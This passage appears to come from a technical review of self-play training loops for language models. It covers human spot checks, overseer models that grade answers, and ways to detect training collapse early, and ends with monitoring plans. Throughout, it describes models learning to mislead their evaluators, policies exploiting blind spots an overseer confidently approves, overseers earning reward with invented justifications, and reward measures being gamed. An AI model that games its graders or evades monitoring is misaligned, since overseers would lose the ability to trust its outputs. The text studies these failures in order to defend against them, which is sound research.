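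GRPO makes deterrence harder because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If people check 1% of answers, there is a 96% chance that they check none of the bad ones in a group of four good and four bad answers, and each bad answer then gets an advantage of +1. If they catch one, its advantage can't fall below −2.65, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. On average, the update therefore reinforces bad answers, however large the penalty. People would have to check about a quarter of all answers to prevent this. Leaving out the division would let the penalty have its full effect, but the updates would be as noisy as before.

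The number of checks also grows with the number of outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play, the theorem-proving loop, generated about 8 million responses. Checking 1% of that many by hand, at 6.25 minutes each, would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

### Correcting the overseer

Labels can correct more verdicts when they are used to train the overseer, because each label can change the overseer's verdicts on other answers. If the overseer learns from 100 labels to recognize a mistake that appears in 5% of 10,000 answers, it can correct up to 500 verdicts. Soft-SVeRL's labelled examples are meant to have this effect.

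Choosing which verdicts to check can also make labels more useful. Suppose an overseer gets 500 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, and 400 of those mistakes are among its 1,000 least confident verdicts. People would find about 10 mistakes by checking 200 of all the verdicts at random, but about 80 by drawing those 200 at random from the uncertain group.

However, they would never see the 100 mistakes that the overseer made confidently. The 40% error rate among the checked verdicts is also a poor estimate of the overall rate, which is 5%. A designer could reserve some random checks for the other 9,000 verdicts, but 50 of these checks would have only a 43% chance of finding at least one mistake.

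In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested targeted labelling on two datasets that record which of two responses people prefer. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and they trained a reward model on those labels. They then found the pairs where the reward model agreed least with GPT-4o's label. They reversed the label if the disagreement was very strong, sent the less clear cases to human labellers, and trained the reward model again.

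On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with labels for 7%. The gain per label was 15.9 times as large as with random labelling on the conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. In a separate test on the conversations, five rounds without human labels left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 75%.

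The "human" labels came with the datasets, so nobody checked anything during the experiment. Xu and colleagues also used a random quarter of each dataset, so labels for 6% of the full dataset covered about a quarter of their pairs. More importantly, the responses were fixed. In a self-play loop, the policy could learn to make mistakes that the overseer confidently approves, and targeted checks would then miss them.

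Checking only the cases where several judges disagree has the same weakness. In Zhou's experiment, the panel of three models unanimously approved 581 (55%) of the later wrong answers, so a person who saw only the disputed cases would have missed all of these. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have unanimously approved about 497.

### Errors that people also miss

The calculations so far assume that people recognize every error they see. If they recognize only 70% of errors, they need 85 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% error rate. If they recognize half and check 1% of answers, the penalty needed rises from 99 to 199 times the gain.

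If human checkers never recognize a particular error, no number of checks will reveal it and no penalty will deter it. Sending them the uncertain cases doesn't help either, because they will approve the error. Training the overseer on their verdicts will teach it to approve the error too.

Training can make such errors more common because it rewards whatever people approve. Zhou cites earlier research that found reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

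### Supervising small steps

Asking people for easier judgments can reduce these mistakes. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the results. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers. The two models then work together to produce the answers that the current model trains on.

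Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model learns where an item ends up after a rule for rearranging 64 items is applied up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 20 rearrangements, the supervisor asks where it would be after 10, then where an item in that position would be after another 10. The other tasks were evaluating variables defined in terms of one another, adding up a function's values over many inputs, finding the shortest path through a network, and identifying which tree in a collection contains a given point.

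A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person in all five tasks. It gave 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The model learned almost as quickly as with supervised learning, but each question took about twice as much computation.

These experiments show that supervising small steps can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but not that people could do the supervising. The algorithm could always divide a problem, and it received correct answers to the simplest questions. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

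Mistakes can also build up. If the model answers simple questions with 99% accuracy and each harder question depends on two independent answers, accuracy falls to 98% at the next level and to about 72% after five levels. In these experiments, mistakes didn't build up enough to prevent learning. Christiano and colleagues also used a slowly averaged copy of the model to answer the subquestions, because early tests suggested this made training more stable.

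### Steering the proposer with human examples

Human examples can also influence which tasks a proposer writes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such examples to R-Zero, whose proposer and solver are separate models. This version, R-Few, uses roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. All the examples are stored before training, so no person checks the loop while it runs.

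Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five of these examples. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, but only those it answers correctly 30–70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones. The paper also describes a bonus for questions that resemble the human examples, but its reward formula omits this bonus, so the examples seem to guide the proposer only through its prompt.

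The table shows average scores across nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a comparison model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

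With 1% of WebInstruct, the smaller model scored 1.7 points higher than with R-Zero, and using 5% added another 0.8 points. For the larger model, the two gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points.

The human examples may not account for all of R-Few's gain over R-Zero, because R-Few also changed how the proposer and solver train. In the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few with 5% of the data averaged 71.0 on mathematics. Training only the solver lowered this to 68.0, and removing either the proposer's initial supervised training or the selection of questions by difficulty lowered it to 69.1. Yu and colleagues don't report a version with these training changes but no human examples.

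The examples seem to have kept the questions more natural. R-Zero's questions became less varied over the first 50 steps and then much longer, whereas R-Few's kept about the same variety and length. But the solver trained for only 100 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how long this would last.

### Live checks on proof graders

Live human checks during training are less common. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and classified nearly all of the research as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that training uses an automatic signal while people audit the results and control deployment.

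Yang and colleagues used live checks to prepare training data for a model that grades proofs. Three language models made five judgments of each generated proof, and only proofs with unanimous verdicts stayed in the dataset. People then checked samples from each batch of proofs that shared a problem source, prompting method and model. Each batch had to pass three rounds, which together covered about 2.5% of its proofs, with a minimum of 30. People had to agree with at least 75% of the verdicts in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.

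Of the 30 batches, 12 failed, even though the judge models had agreed on every verdict in them. This is good evidence that people should also check cases where the judges agree. In the accepted batches, people agreed with an average of 94.3% of the verdicts. But a batch that barely passed, with 27 of 30 verdicts confirmed, could still have about 21% wrong labels at the 90% confidence level that Yang and colleagues used.

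The audit took less than 100 hours, and Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole dataset of about 21,000 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The checks came before the grader's reinforcement learning, so they couldn't detect drift during it.

Software can sometimes replace this labour. *LeanPRM (2026)* labels the steps of written proofs using the first step that Lean rejects, and produced 152,005 labels this way without human annotation. On four of five benchmarks, a grader trained on these labels beat one trained on a set of human labels. The two datasets also contain different proofs, so this result doesn't prove that Lean's labels are more accurate than people's.

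*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example of live human checks inside a policy–overseer loop. Experts scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the overseer learned to predict those scores. An overseer could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason, so experts also graded its explanations. Training on those grades raised the average quality of its explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by another model, without changing the accuracy of its scores.

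The policy then started from the overseer's weights and learned to write proofs that the overseer scored highly. From the second round, the overseer started from a checkpoint that combined the two skills. Weights therefore moved between the two roles in both directions, although the roles trained in separate phases.

The improved policy wrote proofs that were harder to grade, so the overseer needed new labels. Shao and colleagues had the overseer review each proof several times and then check whether the faults it had found were real. If it confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a real fault, they labeled the proof correct. They discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts.

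By the last two rounds, this process had replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure. Repeated reviews can catch a fault that the overseer notices only occasionally. If it notices a fault 20% of the time, 16 independent reviews would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But a fault that it never notices would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct.

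Experts who assessed the final model's proofs judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the loop didn't collapse. But Shao and colleagues don't report how many expert labels they used or what happened without them, so we can't tell from this result how few would have been enough.

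## How can collapse be detected early?

Outside checks only prevent damage if someone acts on them in time. The loop's own reward is a poor guide to when to act, because it can look best when training has failed. In an extreme example from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents to do household tasks in a text game, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. The runs that collapsed ended with near-perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. One collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and mostly repeated its last action. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, which made it look better behaved.

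These agents weren't playing both sides of their own training, but the same thing happens when a solver's repeated attempts agree on wrong answers or an overseer approves everything. Detecting it requires metrics that the training loop doesn't optimize.

### Comparing the reward with the truth

In a training loop that rewards agreement, the most direct measure is what Pu and colleagues call the intrinsic–grounded gap, which is the average agreement reward minus the share of answers that are correct. A loop that uses Python programs can calculate this gap with almost no extra compute because it already runs every program.

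The average gap can hide a problem, though. Suppose 12 of 16 answers to a task agree and the other four are all different. The average agreement reward is 0.58. If the 12 are right, accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is −0.17. If all 16 are wrong, the gap is +0.58. A batch split evenly between these two kinds of task has an average gap of only 0.20, even though the model is confidently wrong on half the tasks. It therefore helps to also record the share of tasks on which most answers agree but are wrong.

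The gap between training reward and measured accuracy doesn't help detect collapse when the reward already comes from Python's output, because the two are then the same. Pu and colleagues' grounded solver still collapsed when ambiguous programs filled its training pool. Detecting this kind of collapse requires a separate set of valid problems.

### What happens as the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues measured how the gap and accuracy change as more invalid tasks get through the gate. They trained the version with two intrinsic rewards at seven leak rates and averaged results from late in each run. The mixed average, which covers several kinds of test, started at about 31%. Dashes mark values that the paper shows only in a plot.

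| Invalid tasks admitted | Training gap | Accuracy on the trained task | Mixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 67.4% | 61.9% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 66.8% | Above start |
| 10% | – | Above start | Above start |
| 20% | – | 65.1% | Above start |
| 40% | – | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| 70% | – | – | 30.5% |
| 100% (no gate) | About 1.0 | 0.7% | Below start |

With a 5% leak, the gap nearly tripled while accuracy barely moved. With a 40% leak, the mixed average looked normal compared with its starting value, but the run with a strict gate had reached 61.9%. A stable run is therefore a better baseline than the model's starting score.

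The jump at 5% may be due more to invalid tasks than to a worse solver. In the earlier example of a 5% leak, 31% of new tasks were invalid. If the solver agreed on a wrong answer to all of those and its gap on valid tasks stayed at 0.16, the overall gap would be 0.69 × 0.16 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.42, close to the measured 0.44. Also measuring the gap on a fixed set of valid tasks would distinguish a contaminated pool from a deteriorating solver.

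The sweep compares separate runs with different leak rates, so it suggests that the gap is a sensitive warning sign but doesn't measure how early the warning comes within a run. An alarm set at 0.3 would also have gone off in the 5% run, which ended almost as well as the strict one. The closest thing to a within-run test is a run in which the gate started leaking at step 150 and accuracy fell between steps 400 and 450. Pu and colleagues report that run's accuracy but not its gap, so we don't know whether the gap would have given any warning during the 250 steps between the start of the leak and the drop in accuracy.

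### Testing the overseer on known answers

An overseer's overall approval rate is hard to interpret because it should rise as the policy improves. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the share of good answers rises from 50% to 90%, the overseer's approval rate rises from 60% to 84% without any change in its standards.

A fixed set of answers with known labels removes this ambiguity. The overseer grades the same good and bad answers throughout training but is never trained on them. Rising approval of the bad answers points to always-yes collapse, and falling approval of the good ones points to always-refuse collapse. The approval rate for good answers minus the rate for bad ones is the overseer's Youden's index.

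A fixed set of labelled answers can't detect mistakes the policy has recently learned to make, such as the more convincing wrong answers in Zhou's self-grading experiment. Detecting these requires labelling new answers from the current policy. If a frozen copy of the original overseer also grades them, as in Zhou's experiment, its grades help show whether the answers or the overseer's standards have changed.

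### What passes the gate, and what the solver gets right

A low share of proposals entering the training pool doesn't necessarily mean the proposer is doing badly. In Pu and colleagues' strict run, the share fell to 0.7%. It stayed about the same at leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that collapsed. They attribute the rise to the solver getting worse, which put more tasks within the system's accepted difficulty range.

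It is more useful to count how many proposals pass each stage of the filter: parsing, running, giving the same output twice, and falling within the difficulty range. A drop in the number of programs that run suggests malformed tasks. If validity is steady but more tasks fall within the difficulty range, the solver may have deteriorated.

A solve rate is also hard to interpret without the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the solver has a 50% chance on every task, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will all succeed or all fail. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, every group will. The average solve rate is 50% in both cases, but in the second GRPO has no training signal.

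In Wang's runs that collapsed, the share of groups in which every attempt failed began rising before the success rate reached zero, then reached 100% and stayed there. In healthy runs it fell to about 25%. A designer should calculate this share from the main reward alone, because small bonuses, such as those for formatting or novelty, can hide it. If four attempts all fail but one earns a bonus of 0.01, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and assigns advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as for one real success and three failures. The update then trains the model to earn the bonus.

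A falling solve rate can mean harder tasks or a weaker solver. Chae and colleagues separated the two by collecting 800 deduction tasks from different points in an Absolute Zero run. They had both the trained 7-billion-parameter model and the original model attempt each task eight times. Later tasks were harder for the same solver, so the proposer had raised the difficulty. This test can't distinguish difficult tasks from ambiguous ones, so the tasks still need a validity check.

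### Entropy by role

Policy entropy is cheap to record because the trainer already has the probability of every token it samples. For each response, the estimate is

H = −(1/T) · Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where T is the number of tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The trainer averages this over responses. An entropy of 0.04 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of about 96%.

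The proposer and solver need separate entropy curves. A solver that can answer a task should have low entropy, but a proposer with equally low entropy will keep writing the same task. In Absolute Zero runs at 3 and 7 billion parameters, Chae and colleagues found that overall entropy fell during training, while the proposer's stayed above the solver's throughout. They suggest that encouraging more varied proposals could slow the decline. The runs show how entropy changes in ordinary training, but they don't provide a threshold for collapse.

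Monitoring entropy alone would have caused several false alarms in Wang's experiments. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. After a collapse, entropy rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so someone who looked only at the end of a run might have thought it had recovered.

Accuracy over many attempts can show a loss of variety more directly. Chae and colleagues found that self-play helped when a model had a few attempts at each problem, but the original model did better with many. This would suggest that training had made the model favor solutions it could already find, although the drop with many attempts wasn't statistically significant.

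### Are the tasks getting narrower?

Simple counts can show whether a proposer is drifting towards trivial tasks, as PopuLoRA's baseline did when its programs became shorter and less deeply nested. But greater complexity isn't always progress, since the long either-or theorems in the Lean experiment were more complex than the originals but less useful.

Coverage measures how widely the tasks are spread. *S-BGM* (2026), a preprint about proposer–solver loops, assigns each question to the nearest of a fixed set of mathematical topics and sorts it by how strongly the solver's answers agree. After five rounds of an R-Zero run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the questions had become much more concentrated in both topic and level of agreement, and performance had already started to fall.

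A simpler version calculates the entropy of the topic shares and converts it into an effective number of topics:

N = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of questions on topic i. With ten equally common topics, N is 10. If one topic accounts for 91% of questions and the other nine for 1% each, N is about 1.6, although all ten still appear.

Assigning each question to the nearest of a fixed set of topics catches a proposer that keeps returning to the same subject, but not one that writes ambiguous questions on many subjects. Because the topics are fixed, the method assigns even nonsense to the nearest one. A designer still needs to read some of the questions, especially those far from every topic's centre.

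### Playing against old snapshots

When the solve rate rises and falls, as PopuLoRA's did, saved snapshots of the proposer and solver can show whether the cause is cycling or an arms race. For example, every 100 steps, the current solver attempts tasks written by each earlier proposer, and earlier solvers attempt the latest tasks.

Testing the current solver on tasks from earlier in training can reveal forgetting. Suppose the solver from step 100 solves 70% of the tasks from that step. If the solver from step 300 solves 85% of them, it has kept the old skills and improved on them. If it solves only 50%, it has forgotten some, even if it does well on its own latest tasks. The answer key has to come from outside the model, because saved versions of the model may share the same mistakes.

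### Do any of these alarms work in advance?

A detector can catch nearly every failure and still be too late to help. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this with alarms for individual responses that degenerate into repetition. On a Mistral model, the detectors flagged 99% of the failures, but the typical first alarm came after the repetition had started. On two other models, it came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started. Training monitors should likewise be tested on whether they predict a collapse as well as whether they recognize one.

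Most evidence about early warning signs comes from runs examined after they failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose number of search steps per episode spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell, and suggests setting an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the probability that the model gave to correct responses declined from about step 60 to step 120 while reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply and training collapsed. A designer could track this probability using a fixed set of correct answers. But both patterns may also occur in many healthy runs, so these examples don't give a false-alarm rate.

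Wang's test is stronger because Wang set the alarm's thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. The alarm went off when entropy had declined, the agent predicted at least 95% of what it would see next, and its episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. In the 14 runs, it caught all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs.

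Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 29% for the detection rate and up to 41% for the false-alarm rate. Wang had also seen entropy fall in two of the healthy runs before designing the rule, and never scored the rule on several later collapses. The rule did not cover a different kind of collapse, which didn't lengthen the episodes.

A larger test is less encouraging. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Absolute Zero Reasoner team) collected 100 failed training runs and 200 healthy ones. They ran each monitor on the logs at up to four points in a run, and used runs from other sources to set its threshold so that it would raise about one false alarm per five healthy runs.

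| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Sudden spike in the loss | 17% |
| Rule based on the size of the gradient | 30% |
| Best language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 36% |
| Decision trees trained on statistics from the curves | 41% |

A threshold on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, but Zhao and colleagues had also used high KL to identify 38 of the failures. The decision trees' successful alarms typically preceded the failure by 60% of the planned training.

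Automatically stopping every run that the decision trees flagged would still usually waste compute. It saved an average of 20% of a full run's compute per failed run but lost 17% per healthy one. If 10 runs in 100 fail, stopping on every alarm saves the equivalent of 2 full runs and loses about 15. At these rates, it saves more than it loses only if nearly half of all runs fail. An alarm like this should instead trigger an outside test that uses little compute.

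The failures in these general training runs were visible in metrics, for example as a fall in reward, so a shared-weight loop whose reward stayed high while accuracy fell might have counted as healthy. The monitors also relied mainly on ordinary logs. No experiment has yet measured how well planted wrong answers or a fixed set of valid tasks would predict collapse in such a loop, or how many false alarms they would raise.

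### When a measure stops being a check

Rewarding a model for variety can make measured variety a less reliable warning of collapse. R-Zero penalizes repeated questions, and its penalty fell while actual repetition rose. The penalty may still be worth having, but the score it is based on no longer provides independent evidence of variety.

*S-BGM* shrinks the updates to both roles when its coverage measure falls below a target. This doesn't directly reward the proposer for gaming the measure, but it makes the measure harder to interpret. Steady coverage could mean that the loop is healthy or that the updates have nearly stopped. A designer who uses one measure to control training therefore needs another that doesn't affect training.

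Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score can overstate its accuracy. With 500 test problems and 60% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints could look up to about 4 points better than it is. A second test set, used only after training ends, avoids this bias.

### A monitoring plan for a proposer–solver run

In a 500-step run where one model writes and solves Python tasks and the solver is rewarded for agreement, the first step in detecting collapse early is to have a stable reference run for comparison. The reference run uses the same model, a strict gate and rewards from running Python. It should also last 500 steps and improve on outside tests throughout. Two or three reference runs are better, because one can't show how much healthy runs vary.

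He et al. suggest a test for choosing which model to train. They train each candidate with a majority-vote reward and record the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training with true answers, and the test took less than a fifth as much computation as that training. The test helps compare models before a run, but waiting for accuracy to fall below 1% would detect collapse far too late during one.

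The thresholds below are starting points to adjust using the reference runs.

| Measure | How often | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus accuracy on 100 fixed valid tasks, 8 attempts each | Every 25 steps | 0.15 above the reference run |
| Share of proposals that run and repeat their output | Every step, averaged over 20 | Half the reference run's share |
| Share of groups with identical rewards; entropy of each role | Every step, averaged over 20 | Outside the reference run's range |
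| Effective number of topics; average program length and nesting | Every 25 steps | Half the reference run's value |
| Accuracy on 500 held-out problems of the trained type | Every 25 steps | 5 points below the reference run, twice in a row |
| Solve rate on tasks from old snapshots | Every 100 steps | 5 points below the old solver's own rate |

The two tests on fixed problems require the model to generate 1,300 answers every 25 steps. In a setup like Pu and colleagues', where most of the work is estimating difficulty, the training loop generates about 32,000 answers in those 25 steps, so the tests add roughly 4%.

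Requiring two bad results in a row reduces the false alarms that frequent checks produce. Suppose a team checks five measures 50 times each, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 92%. Requiring two in a row on the same measure reduces this to about 2%, though successive checks are rarely fully independent.

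If an internal measure sets off an alarm, the team should run the held-out test immediately and read a sample of recent tasks. If held-out accuracy has fallen, the team should stop the run and roll back.

Recovering from a collapse can depend on rolling back far enough. Wang resumed one collapsed run from a checkpoint 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero and removed the division by the standard deviation. This change prevents the collapse if made from the start, but here success stayed at zero for the next 50 steps. In another run, phasing out the extra reward before performance began to fall avoided the collapse. The safest checkpoint is therefore the last one that passed every outside test, which may be earlier than the last one before the alarm, so the team needs to keep checkpoints long enough to still have it.

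The team should restore the training pool along with the model. Pu and colleagues' pool holds up to 16,384 tasks, and the solver keeps practising old ones, so a restored model would train on the same bad tasks again. The team should remove every task that entered after the chosen checkpoint and recheck the rest. It should also tighten the gate, for example by requiring three matching runs of each program, because restarting without changes risks the same failure.

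### A monitoring plan for a policy–overseer run

When a model grades its own answers against checklists, as in Soft-SVeRL, it is important to know whether its answering or its grading has changed. This plan uses the start of the run as the baseline because the grader's standards shouldn't loosen during training.

| Measure | How often | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of 200 known bad and 200 known good answers | Every 10 steps | Bad approvals up 10 points, or good approvals down 10 |
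| Accuracy on held-out instructions that fixed rules can check | Every 25 steps | 5 points below the start, twice in a row |
| Approval minus true accuracy on 200 new answers | Every 50 steps | Up 10 points |
| Approval of new wrong answers by a frozen copy of the overseer | Every 50 steps | Up 10 points |

The first check takes only 400 verdicts at one per answer, about as many as Soft-SVeRL needs to grade eight answers to a single instruction with eight votes per checklist item. The checks on new answers take more work if people have to label the answers, and 200 labels are enough to detect only fairly large changes.

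In Dash and colleagues' unprotected run, IFEval accuracy fell by 18.8 points in 400 steps. If the fall was steady, accuracy would have been down more than 5 points at the checks on steps 125 and 150, and the second check would have stopped the run after a loss of about 7 points. The known bad answers might have given an earlier warning, but Dash and colleagues didn't track approval on a fixed set.

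The response depends on which measure got worse. If the current overseer approves more of the known bad answers, the team should restore an earlier checkpoint, discard replay data the overseer has labelled since that checkpoint, and add trusted labels before resuming. If only the new wrong answers have become more convincing, going back to an older overseer won't help, because it would approve them too. The team needs to label some of those answers and train the overseer to reject them, or use a stronger judge. Any planted answers that enter the overseer's training data can no longer serve as a test, so the team has to replace them.
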